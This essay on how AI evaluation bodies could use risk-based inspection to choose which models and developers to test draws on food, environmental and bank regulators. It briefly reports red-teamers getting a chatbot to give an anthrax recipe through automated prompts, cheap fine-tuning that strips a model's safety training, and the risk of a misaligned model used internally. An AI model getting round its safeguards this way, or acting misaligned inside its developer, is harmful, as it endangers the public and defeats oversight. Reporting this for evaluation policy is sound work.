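# How AI evaluation bodies should choose which models and developers to scrutinize

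## What evaluation bodies do and what risk-based inspection is

An AI evaluation body is a public institute or independent organisation that tests AI models or reviews how their developers handle safety. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the EU AI Office and METR, an American non-profit. None can examine every model and developer in depth, so each has to choose which to examine. Inspectorates for food, factories, pollution and banking have made the same kind of choice for decades. Most now use risk-based inspection, which means they estimate how likely each business is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, and send inspectors accordingly. An AI evaluation body can borrow from this practice to the extent that its work resembles theirs.

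### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or what a determined user can get out of it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) lists the main methods, which vary widely in cost. The cheapest is a set of questions that a computer can mark. The institute has one set for chemistry and one for biology, each with more than 280 questions, and people with doctorates in the subject score only 40 to 50%. A long-form task asks for a whole piece of work, such as a written protocol for a laboratory procedure. Agent tasks put the model in a simulated environment, such as a computer network, and let it act. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another without it, and the difference between their results is the measure of danger. Using this method, the institute found that non-experts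 with access to frontier models (the most capable of their time) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

Other evaluations test a model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes a session in which four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. It refused, but after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The team reports its findings to the developer, who tries to fix the fault.

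The institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so anyone deciding what to test next has to compare how vulnerable systems are. In one comparison, two models released six months apart differed forty-fold in the expert effort needed to break their safeguards.

Scrutiny can also mean reading a developer's internal records of how it trained a model, what went wrong in its own tests, and who can access the model's parameters. The British testers cannot see much of this. According to The Star, they receive no information about how the leading models are trained.

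### Who carries out evaluations, and by what right

The UK institute was set up in November 2023 and tests models by agreement with their developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill, which a dispute with Washington interrupted for 17 days in autumn 2026. They count similar bodies in ten other countries.

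CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the US Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most writing about it still uses the older abbreviation. It too works by consent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements with the major developers to test models before release for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Since June 2026, the security agencies have also had a role, under an executive order that invites but does not require developers to submit their most powerful models for review. The White House settled the terms of this framework in August but had still not published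 them when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on September 10.

The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is the exception. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, require access to a model to evaluate it, and fine developers that refuse. Developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train have the heaviest duties.

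METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has no official standing. It sees what developers agree to show it, and much of its influence comes through its methods. The British institute, for example, uses METR's technique of measuring a model's ability by how many hours a skilled human would need for the tasks the model can finish.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about the safety of AI systems rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on outside testers whom the companies select. This is fair to the extent that developers outside the EU still decide whether testers get access, but "entirely" is too strong because no company selected the British institute.

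### How little capacity there is

The UK institute is one of the largest of these bodies. The Star reports that it has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, but doesn't give the period the funding covers. The annual accounts of DSIT, the ministry that funds it, list £240 million within a four-year budget starting in 2026–27, or about £60 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. That ratio is consistent with the DSIT accounts at the exchange rate The Star used. CAISI has also had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months, and it has stopped publishing its research.

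More money would not quickly remove the limit, because the work needs people the developers also want to hire. The UK institute pays at most £145,000 a year below senior leadership, and The Star reports that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there.

With this capacity, the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, or about 15 a year. A shallow look at many models takes much less work. FedScoop reports that Scale AI, a company that builds tests with CAISI, has run its new 600-question chemistry benchmark on roughly 30 frontier models. That one benchmark covered about as many models as the institute had studied in two years with its whole range of methods. So a body with a modest budget can probably give every important model a quick automated test, but it has to ration red-teaming, uplift studies and weeks of expert attention.

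Evaluation bodies also have little time. In the United States, they may get up to 30 days with a model before it goes to other trusted partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. The British institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April 2026.

### Where risk-based inspection came from

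Inspectors were once supposed to visit everyone in turn and check them against the rules. *Regulatory inspection and the changing legitimacy of health and safety* (Almond and Esbester, 2018) traces the decline of this ideal in British workplaces. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens found that routine visits took up most inspectors' days and were often "brief, superficial, and…unproductive". It wanted firms to learn to police themselves and inspectors to concentrate on serious problems. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which Parliament created two years later, worked this way well before the phrase "risk-based" became common.

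The idea became general policy in 2005 through the Hampton Review, which the UK Treasury had commissioned from the businessman Philip Hampton to examine the burden of inspection. The review praised the risk-based schemes already running at the HSE, the Environment Agency, the Food Standards Agency and the Financial Services Authority. It recommended that every regulator adopt one, with a small share of random inspections as a check. Within two years, British regulators had a statutory duty to do so.

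Risk-based inspection spread from there to other countries, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that advises its members on economic policy, included it in its "better regulation" programme. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) shows that much of the spread came from agencies copying one another. Australia's prudential regulator built its scheme from the Canadian and British ones, and regulators in the Netherlands and Indonesia then adapted the Australian version. Portugal's environmental inspectorate combined a Dutch model with an Irish one that drew on the English model.

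Hampton had two aims that sometimes conflict: to direct inspectors to the worst risks and to cut the cost of inspection to business. Almond and Esbester show how much of the later history followed from the second aim. The HSE, which Hampton had held up as a model of good targeting, halved its inspection rate between 2004 and 2007. Over the longer run, inspections fell from 481,000 in 1975 to 246,000 in 1985 and 23,470 in 2013–14. Better targeting may justify some of that fall. But British governments used the language of risk to decide how many inspections were enough as well as whom to inspect first, and a risk score is only a guide to the latter. AI evaluation bodies, by contrast, never had a programme of universal inspection to cut, and they need a way to ration the little capacity they have.

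### The inspection cycle

Risk-based schemes differ in detail but follow the same general cycle. The regulator starts with a list of everyone it could inspect. It must decide which harms it is trying to prevent and how much harm it will tolerate, which Black and Baldwin call its risk appetite. They observe that politics often determines this appetite, because a regulator can accept only as much failure as ministers, newspapers and the public will forgive.

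It then scores each candidate. Most scoring formulas rest, sometimes loosely, on a simple product:

risk = probability × impact

Impact is how bad the harm would be, and probability is how likely it is. To estimate them, regulators look at the inherent risk of the activity (a chemical works beside a river is dangerous however well it is run) and at the quality of management, including the firm's past record. The result may be a traffic-light rating or a finer scale; the Financial Services Authority had fifteen categories. Some schemes rely mostly on arithmetic and others mostly on judgement. Giving the result as a number can make a judgement look like a calculation, because it doesn't show any doubts the assessor had.

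Next, the regulator gives high scorers longer or more frequent visits and low scorers a light check or none. Inspectors carry out the visits, and the regulator uses their findings to update the scores and start the next round with a revised list. Black and Baldwin caution that, in practice, regulators do not always allocate resources according to the scores.

They also claim that risk-based schemes have the modest benefit of letting other people see and argue with a regulator's choice of whom to visit. Regulators have always had more rules than they could enforce and have always made such choices, if only by habit or convenience.

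### Why scoring alone is too narrow

Black and Baldwin wrote just after the financial crisis of 2007–9, in which Britain's risk-based supervision had failed to prevent the collapse of its banks. They did not conclude that regulators should abandon the method, but they argued that a score shows only which candidates look most dangerous. In their view, a regulator who relies on the score alone will go wrong, because regulators must also respond to five other things.

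The behaviour and attitudes of firms come first, which they illustrate with two invented companies. Millco presents 80 units of risk, and £5,000 of enforcement would reduce that to 20 because its managers are organised and willing. Scatterco presents 90 units, but the same £5,000 would only reduce that to 70 because the company is chaotic and spread over many sites. A regulator that goes by the score alone visits Scatterco and removes 20 units of risk, when it could have removed 60 at Millco. They propose assessing a firm's amenability, meaning how readily it would change under pressure, separately from its risk score. If a regulator combined the two, it would either raise the scores of stubborn firms and spend more where enforcement achieves least, or lower them and reward stubbornness.

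The bank supervisors scored each firm separately and paid too little attention to how the wider economy could bring a bank down, or how one bank's failure could spread to others. A regulator's tools can also undermine each other, because a firm that fears punishment may stop talking to the people trying to advise it. This risk is particularly relevant to an evaluation body whose access depends on goodwill.

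The last two are the regulator's own performance and change over time. A regulator has to measure its performance to know whether its visits do any good. Most schemes assess risk only at a single point in time. Black and Baldwin single out the Canadian banking supervisor because it made its staff record whether each firm's risk was rising or falling, and how fast.

An acknowledged difficulty with risk-based inspection is predicting what a visit will achieve. A regulator can estimate this if it has made thousands of similar visits before, but the return on its effort is extremely hard to predict when serious events are rare and each case is different. AI evaluation is much closer to the second situation.

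### How an AI evaluation body differs from an inspectorate

An evaluation body has few candidates to choose from. Even at its most stretched, the HSE inspected over 23,000 premises in a year, compared with the British institute's 15 or so frontier systems. A committee could discuss so few cases individually, so it is fair to ask what a formula would add.

The candidates also change faster than a slaughterhouse, which is much the same from one year to the next. In the institute's tests of self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. A score can therefore be out of date before anyone acts on it.

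There is hardly any record of serious harm from which to estimate probabilities. Incidents have begun to accumulate, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention AI agents that hacked governments and terrorists who tried to turn language models into weapons. But a handful of dissimilar events over a few years is much weaker evidence than the violation records available to food or workplace inspectorates, and the harms that worry evaluation bodies most have not happened.

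Evaluation bodies also have weak legal powers. A factory inspector can generally enter a factory, but outside the EU an evaluation body needs the developer's permission to test even the model it has identified as the most dangerous.

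## Making the list of models and developers that could be examined

A model or developer that is missing from an evaluation body's list gets no risk score, however dangerous it is. The entry threshold, which is the rule for getting onto the list, therefore matters at least as much as the scoring formula. It is also harder to check, because the body's own records don't show which cases it wrongly left out.

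Inspectorates mostly build their lists by making businesses register or apply for a permit. Anyone opening a food business in Britain must register with the local council at least 28 days before trading. Registration costs nothing and the council can't refuse it, so most owners have little reason to avoid it. Waste permits cost money and bring inspections, so an operator without one can undercut competitors. The Environment Agency, which regulates waste sites in England, scores only permit holders, which leaves out anyone who dumps waste without a permit.

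Hoad's Wood, a protected woodland in Kent, shows how badly this can go wrong. Criminals dumped more than 30,000 tonnes of household and construction waste there, and the House of Lords Environment and Climate Change Committee examined the case in its 2025 inquiry into waste crime. Local people had repeatedly reported the dumping before the agency obtained a court order closing the site in January 2024. The clean-up bill is about £15 million. Scoring permitted sites more accurately would have made no difference, because the wood was not a permitted site. The agency needed a faster way to act on reports about places outside its list.

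The largest AI developers are easy to identify, but there is no general register of the models and developers that could be evaluated. Each existing list is based on an evaluation body's own criteria, a law or an agreement with developers, and these lists do not match.

### The UK institute's criteria

The UK institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, published its criteria in a February 2024 policy paper (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It would choose models by estimating the risk that a system had harmful capabilities, using inputs such as training compute and how easily people were expected to be able to access the system. It planned to develop more rigorous estimates later. Openly released systems were eligible, and so were narrow models that could cause harm in one field.

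In practice, the AI Security Institute focused more narrowly in its first year on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones at general-purpose tasks, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It identified them partly through scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to become more capable as developers use more compute to train them. The institute conceded that this "could miss other systems that may pose risk".

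Neither document gives a number for any of these criteria. That lets the institute respond quickly when a surprising model appears, which is valuable in this field. But outsiders cannot tell whether the institute considered a particular model and decided not to examine it or never considered it, and these mistakes need different remedies. The institute could fix this without revealing its test methods by keeping a dated list of every model it considered.

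### Thresholds in European and state law

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which means capabilities on a par with the most advanced models or an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities despite the compute, and the Commission then decides. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in this class.

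A model below 10^25 FLOP can still enter. The Commission can designate one on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Annex XIII of the Act sets out what the Commission must weigh:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
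- its results on benchmarks
- its reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

The alert is most useful for models that the compute rule misses, because it gives people outside the Commission a formal way to propose them. The Commission can also change the compute threshold without new legislation. Under the Act's timetable, it can enforce the rules for general-purpose models from August 2026.

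California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. A developer above that threshold is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, while smaller companies above the compute threshold have lighter duties. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions.

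New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, combined a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a training cost of $100 million, and also covered some cheaper models trained using a larger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same $500 million revenue test. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

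Crossing the threshold in California or New York obliges a developer to publish and report certain information, but not to submit its model for testing. An evaluation body can use that information to fill its own list. The revenue test is a poor guide for that list because it would miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing but trains models as capable as anyone's. Venture investors like the test because it avoids a problem with cost thresholds. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* points out that several companies often train one model in stages, which makes it hard to say whose training cost a regulator should count. That is a real difficulty, though a16z also invests in the kind of company that a revenue test would exempt.

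### The American executive order

The newest American rule is based on what a model can do. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) directs the security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Developers can ask for a ruling on a model they are still building. If it qualifies, they can choose whether to grant the 30 days of early access.

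The White House had still not published the framework for this process when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model". The threshold is classified, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the government will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

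Outsiders know the framework's definition of a covered model only through people who attended briefings. They told Axios that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models and will probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so the process may cover little of what developers use internally before then.

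Only part of this is voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objects in Breaking Defense (2026) that a developer can refuse access but can't refuse the label or contest the benchmark behind it. Events soon after the order also gave developers reason to fear the government's attention. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center opposes the administration's approach, and "de facto licensing" is its own interpretation; the programme's text rules out licensing. Still, if companies fear the consequences of being listed, they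 will be less willing to come forward.

A capability threshold measures something closer to the danger itself than a compute threshold does. But evaluators have to test a model to learn whether it crosses the threshold, so they can't use the benchmark to decide which models to test first. The NSA can run the benchmark on released models without anyone's help, but for unreleased ones it depends largely on developers asking for a ruling. A benchmark of hacking ability also can't identify a model that is dangerous because of what it can do in biology. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests adding a public screen, based on compute or capability, alongside the classified tests. This would at least tell developers whether they are under review, and it would give the NSA a wider pool of models to start from.

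### Lists made by agreement

Some American lists consist only of the companies that agreed to be on them. CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that Meta was still outside the voluntary review programme in late June, when the White House was publicly urging it to join.

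In September, six company leaders signed a separate accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The six have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

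Microsoft agreed to testing but did not join the accord, and Amazon did not agree to either. These differences reflect what each company was willing to sign, and are very weak evidence of which company is riskier. An evaluation body can use an agreement to get access, but it should draw up its list before asking who will cooperate. Otherwise, developers that refuse will be left off the list, when they should stay on it as known gaps.

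### How many models cross each line

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP. These 90% ranges depend on assumptions about how fast spending on compute will grow and how developers will divide compute between models.

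They also tried a moving threshold. If the list includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which is about the number of systems the UK institute has been studying each year. A fixed threshold would soon give the institute several times more candidates than it can study closely, whereas a moving one would keep the number steady. But the moving threshold would also drop models when someone trained a bigger one, even if the dropped models were still as dangerous as before.

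A long list is not much of a problem for an evaluation body. Adding a model to the candidates for testing takes a few minutes and does not burden the developer, as long as no penalty follows. A legal threshold, by contrast, has to be narrow and predictable because crossing it creates duties and costs for a company. Even 300 models would be a short list for a food inspectorate, and CAISI's partner Scale AI has already run one benchmark on about 30. It therefore makes sense to keep the entry threshold low and use the scores to narrow the list.

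### Why training compute is a weakening proxy

Caputo (2025) explains that compute became the usual threshold because regulators could see who was buying the chips for large training runs and could use scaling laws to predict roughly how capable the resulting models would be. They could therefore prepare before a model existed and leave small companies alone. This approach assumed that most of a model's ability came from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Caputo argued in early 2025 that this assumption was already failing.

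*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, to illustrate the limits of training-compute thresholds. OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem before answering, and it did better when it had more time to think. A training threshold does not count the computation a model uses while answering, which is called test-time compute. The smaller o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, the Californian bill that preceded SB 53, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A model's capability also depends on how much its user spends on running it, so no single training figure can capture what it can do.

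Post-training, the stages after pretraining, accounts for a growing share of training compute. When lawmakers first wrote compute thresholds, the usual view was that pretraining used about 99% of it. By mid-2025 observers put post-training at 10 to 20% and expected it to grow. Much of the new post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that reinforcement learning can need far less compute than pretraining for a comparable gain in ability. An outsider who estimates compute from the size of a model and its training data will therefore miss a growing part of what makes the model capable.

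Distillation makes compute even harder to count. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, uses its outputs to train a small one and releases only the small one. Whether the small model crosses a threshold depends on whether the teacher's compute counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) reports that the European Commission favours counting it. The paper also warns against counting only the final, complete training run, because a developer could then leave much of its compute uncounted, including abandoned branches and repeated work. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise more questions. Should a regulator count the compute that generated artificial training data? If a model keeps learning after release, does all its use count as training? If a developer uses a better design discovered by a listed model to train a new model with little compute, should the new model also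 be listed?

Regulators could answer each of these questions, but different states may answer them differently, and a company near the threshold will prefer whichever answer keeps it below. A fixed compute threshold also covers more and more ordinary models as compute gets cheaper, and regulators may devote their limited attention to those.

An alternative is to define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system whose results on a broad set of benchmarks are no more than a year behind the best. This avoids most of the counting problems, but the list grows when progress is fast, because many systems then match the best of a year ago, and shrinks when progress is slow. Thresholds based on specific dangerous abilities have a worse problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers have a reason not to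 look for such an ability if they know that finding it will bring regulation.

Compute still has the advantage that developers know it before a model exists, and others can sometimes estimate it without access. The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* suggests that Congress set a basic definition in statute and let an agency refine and update it, which would at least keep the definition from going out of date as quickly. Evaluation bodies have more freedom than Congress. They can list a model for any one of high compute, strong benchmark results or wide use, and never exclude one because its compute is low.

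### Listing models or listing developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should pick out companies, and that the search for a better model threshold is mostly a mistake. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. By their count, five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and that group changes much more slowly than its products do.

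Their main argument is that some risks don't come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, and tests of the company's models would reveal neither problem. Some risks also arise when models are combined, as when a highly capable agent that knows little about biology works with a weaker model that knows the subject. They compare AI with banking, where a process failure can make a safe product dangerous overnight, and contrast both with medicines, which don't usually become riskier after they leave the factory because of something the manufacturer does.

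Listing developers also removes the problem of deciding what a "new model" is. Companies constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a rule that applies to each new release has to specify which changes count. A listed company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found, and separately before a major decision, whatever it called the product.

One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this trick in banking and labour law, and that it would be obvious in such a small industry. I think they are right about the famous companies, but I am less sure about foreign groups with opaque accounts.

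Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities will spread to developers well behind the frontier. They accept that a list of the biggest spenders will then omit many of the people who can do serious harm. They maintain that the largest developers would still need special oversight because their systems would pose distinctive risks, but admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. A few months earlier, the Institute for Law and AI had favored, for the time being, compute thresholds combined with other measures over developer-level thresholds, though it expected any fixed number to become obsolete.

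An evaluation body doesn't have to take a side in this dispute, much of which is about which companies should have legal duties. It tests models and reviews developers' practices, so it needs a list of each, with every model linked to the company or group that made it. A worrying result for one model can then prompt a review of its developer, and weak security at a developer can prompt a closer look at all its models. The list of developers includes a small developer if one of its models is alarming, and a large developer because of its size, even if its model is unremarkable.

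### What the current lists miss

Models that a company uses only internally are the most serious omission. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm without ever reaching the public, and Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer using a powerful model to trade on financial markets. A developer might also use a misaligned model to help build its successors or monitor the company's security. Most of the entry rules depend on release in some way. The EU AI Act applies mainly to models on the European market, and the American process is timed around the date when a developer shares a model with partners. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but that office responds to disasters and does not test models. An evaluation body would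 have to ask each developer for an inventory of the models it uses internally, and list them whether or not it can test them.

No list could include every modified copy of an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model, retrain it and share the result. Simon Lermen and colleagues, in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), removed most of the refusals from Meta's largest chat model of the time for less than $200, using one graphics processor. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a modified model as a new one, with a new responsible provider, only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the threshold of 10^25 operations, a single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about a century to do that much work. Evaluation bodies can deal with most modified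 copies by removing the original model's safeguards themselves and testing the result. This would not catch a copy that someone had taught a dangerous new skill, so they would still need to watch the most popular modified versions on model-sharing sites.

Narrow scientific tools fall outside nearly every rule. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2025), Thomas Hayes and colleagues describe ESM3, a protein-design model that took about 10^24 FLOP to train. That is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one, and ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have included ESM3, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. ESM3 is only an example of scale, and its compute is not evidence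 that it is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues also leave narrow tools out of their definition, but suggest that separate thresholds for particular kinds of risk could bring some of them in. The UK institute could list such tools without changing its policy, because its 2024 criteria already allow for them.

Coverage also has a geographic gap. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese system that outside testers had examined before its release. Foreign testers may face legal barriers to access, and governments may not want them involved. But once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can test it without permission. The White House framework excludes open models, but an evaluation body can still list them on the day they appear.

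Finding the remaining cases depends on tips, as it did at Hoad's Wood. Researchers notice strange results, customers run into unexpected abilities, and employees know about models that outsiders have never heard of. The EU's scientific panel has a formal channel for raising such cases with the Commission. Other evaluation bodies could set up a channel that anyone can use. A named official would have to decide within a few days whether to add each case to the list, and record the reason for any refusal.

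## Turning information into a risk score

Once an evaluation body has its list, it needs to rank the candidates. To do that, it has to decide which facts about a model count, how much each one counts and how to combine them. Three groups of British regulators made these decisions in quite different ways: local councils for food, the Environment Agency for industrial sites, and the former Financial Services Authority (FSA) for banks and other financial firms.

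### Food businesses: adding up points

Council inspectors in England score a food business when they visit, and the total decides how soon they come back. Borraz, Beaussier and colleagues (2022), in *Why regulators assess risk differently*, set out the points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Type of food and how the business handles it | 5, 10, 30 or 40 |
| Method of processing | 0 or 20 |
| Number of consumers at risk | 0, 5, 10 or 15 |
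| Food meant for a vulnerable group of more than 20 people | 0 or 22 |
| Significant risk of contamination with dangerous microbes or toxins | 0 or 20 |
| Current compliance with food safety rules | 0 to 25 |
| Confidence in management | 0 to 30 |

The first five rows measure how much harm unsafe food from the business could do, and carry more than half of the points. The last two measure how likely something is to go wrong, and depend on the inspector's judgement. The score is the sum of all seven rows and runs from 5 to 172. In the first row, a factory that makes high-risk food gets 40 points, a restaurant that cooks it gets 30, and a caterer that serves fewer than 20 meals a day gets 10, according to Cornwall Council's *Guide to food inspection scores*.

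The code of practice in force in 2017 converted the total into a maximum gap between visits. The gap was six months for 92 points or more, a year for 72 to 91, 18 months for 52 to 71, and two years for 31 to 51. Businesses with 30 points or fewer got a visit every three years or some lighter check. A restaurant with 30 points for its food and 5 for its number of customers would total 45 if the inspector added 10 for compliance and management, so its next visit could be up to two years away. If standards slipped and those 10 points became 40, the total would be 75 and the next visit would be due within a year.

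A hospital kitchen with 30 points for its food and 22 for its vulnerable customers scores at least 52, however well its managers run it. A score of 52 allows 18 months between visits, so an official at the Food Standards Agency, which oversees the scheme, was exaggerating a little when they complained to Borraz and colleagues that a hospital kitchen would always be in the highest risk category. The minimum score seems reasonable for a place where an outbreak could kill people, because the inspector's confidence in the managers might be misplaced.

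A sum also lets good marks cancel out a bad one. Councils avoid this in the hygiene rating that restaurants display to customers, which they calculate from the compliance and management scores. According to Derby City Council's *Food rating scoring explained* (2018), a business is rated "very good" only if its total is 15 or less and no single score is above 5.

### Industrial sites: scoring risk and workload together

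The Environment Agency's scheme was called OPRA, short for Operational Risk Appraisal. It gave each complex industrial or waste site five grades:

- complexity, meaning the type of activity and the hazardous materials on site
- emissions and inputs
- location, including the distance to homes, protected habitats and water
- operator performance, meaning management systems and recent enforcement action
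- compliance, based on the year's breaches of the site's permit

Each grade ran from A, the lowest risk, to E, or to F for compliance. In the Environment Agency's published data (2019), a site's total risk is the sum of its five grades.

The emissions grade is the best designed of these. The Environment Agency's *Opra for EPR version 3.91* (2017) defines it by an index of how much a site may release: under 10 is an A, 10 to 99 a B, 100 to 999 a C, and so on up to E at 10,000 or more. Each grade therefore means roughly ten times as much pollution as the one before, and two inspectors with the same data will give the same grade.

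The compliance grade is harder to interpret. Each breach earned 60, 31, 4 or 0.1 points depending on its seriousness. The agency based these points on how much extra work each type of breach usually caused its staff, and allowed for the costs it recovered in court after the most serious ones. The points therefore partly measured workload, which made sense because the scheme also set operators' fees. The grading remained in use when a new charging scheme replaced OPRA. A site with no points gets 5% off its annual charge and a site with 150 or more pays triple, according to the Environment Agency's *Compliance ratings waste and installations*. But a site that makes more work for staff isn't necessarily more dangerous, and an AI evaluation body has no fees to set, so it should keep any estimate of a case's workload out of the risk score.

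OPRA was also slow. Breaches that inspectors recorded in 2014 determined the compliance grade for 2016. That delay is tolerable for a chemical works, but an AI developer could replace its main model several times in two years.

Inspectors' visits followed the risk score less closely for waste sites than for food businesses. When OPRA was introduced for waste sites, the score was supposed to set how often inspectors visited, and its environmental part set a minimum, according to edie's *Meacher cracks down on poor waste sites*. But the National Audit Office (2002) found that the agency planned an average of 15 visits to each licensed site in 2001–02, although government guidance had since 2000 allowed it to visit well-run, low-risk sites less often. Two decades later, the agency was trying to inspect every permitted site at least once a year, but in 2022 it left 29% of them uninspected. The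 Office for Environmental Protection's *A Review of Environment Agency Inspections in the Waste Operations and Installations* (2026) found that the agency automatically recorded these sites as band A, the best compliance grade.

Every scoring scheme needs a rule for missing information, and this one treats a site that nobody has visited as if it had a clean record. *Guidance on Risk-Based Inspection*, a manual on the Kosovan government's inspection website, describes a more cautious practice, in which a business with no known history usually gets a middle score for history until its first inspection. This rule matters more for AI than for waste, because evaluation bodies have little or no information about many of the models on their lists.

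### Financial firms: size first

The FSA's system was called ARROW, the Advanced, Risk-Responsive Operating Framework. It multiplied impact by probability and rated firms as low, medium-low, medium-high or high risk, according to Professional Adviser's *FSA explains Arrow risk framework*.

The National Audit Office's *A Review under Section 12 of the Financial Services and Markets Act* (2007) describes how supervisors estimated impact and probability. They based impact mostly on the firm's size, because the failure of a large firm would hurt more customers and do more damage to confidence in the market. For probability, they rated the firm's economic environment, business model, controls and governance, then combined these judgements into an overall rating. In the example the review reproduces, some of the individual ratings are high, but the firm's overall rating is medium-low.

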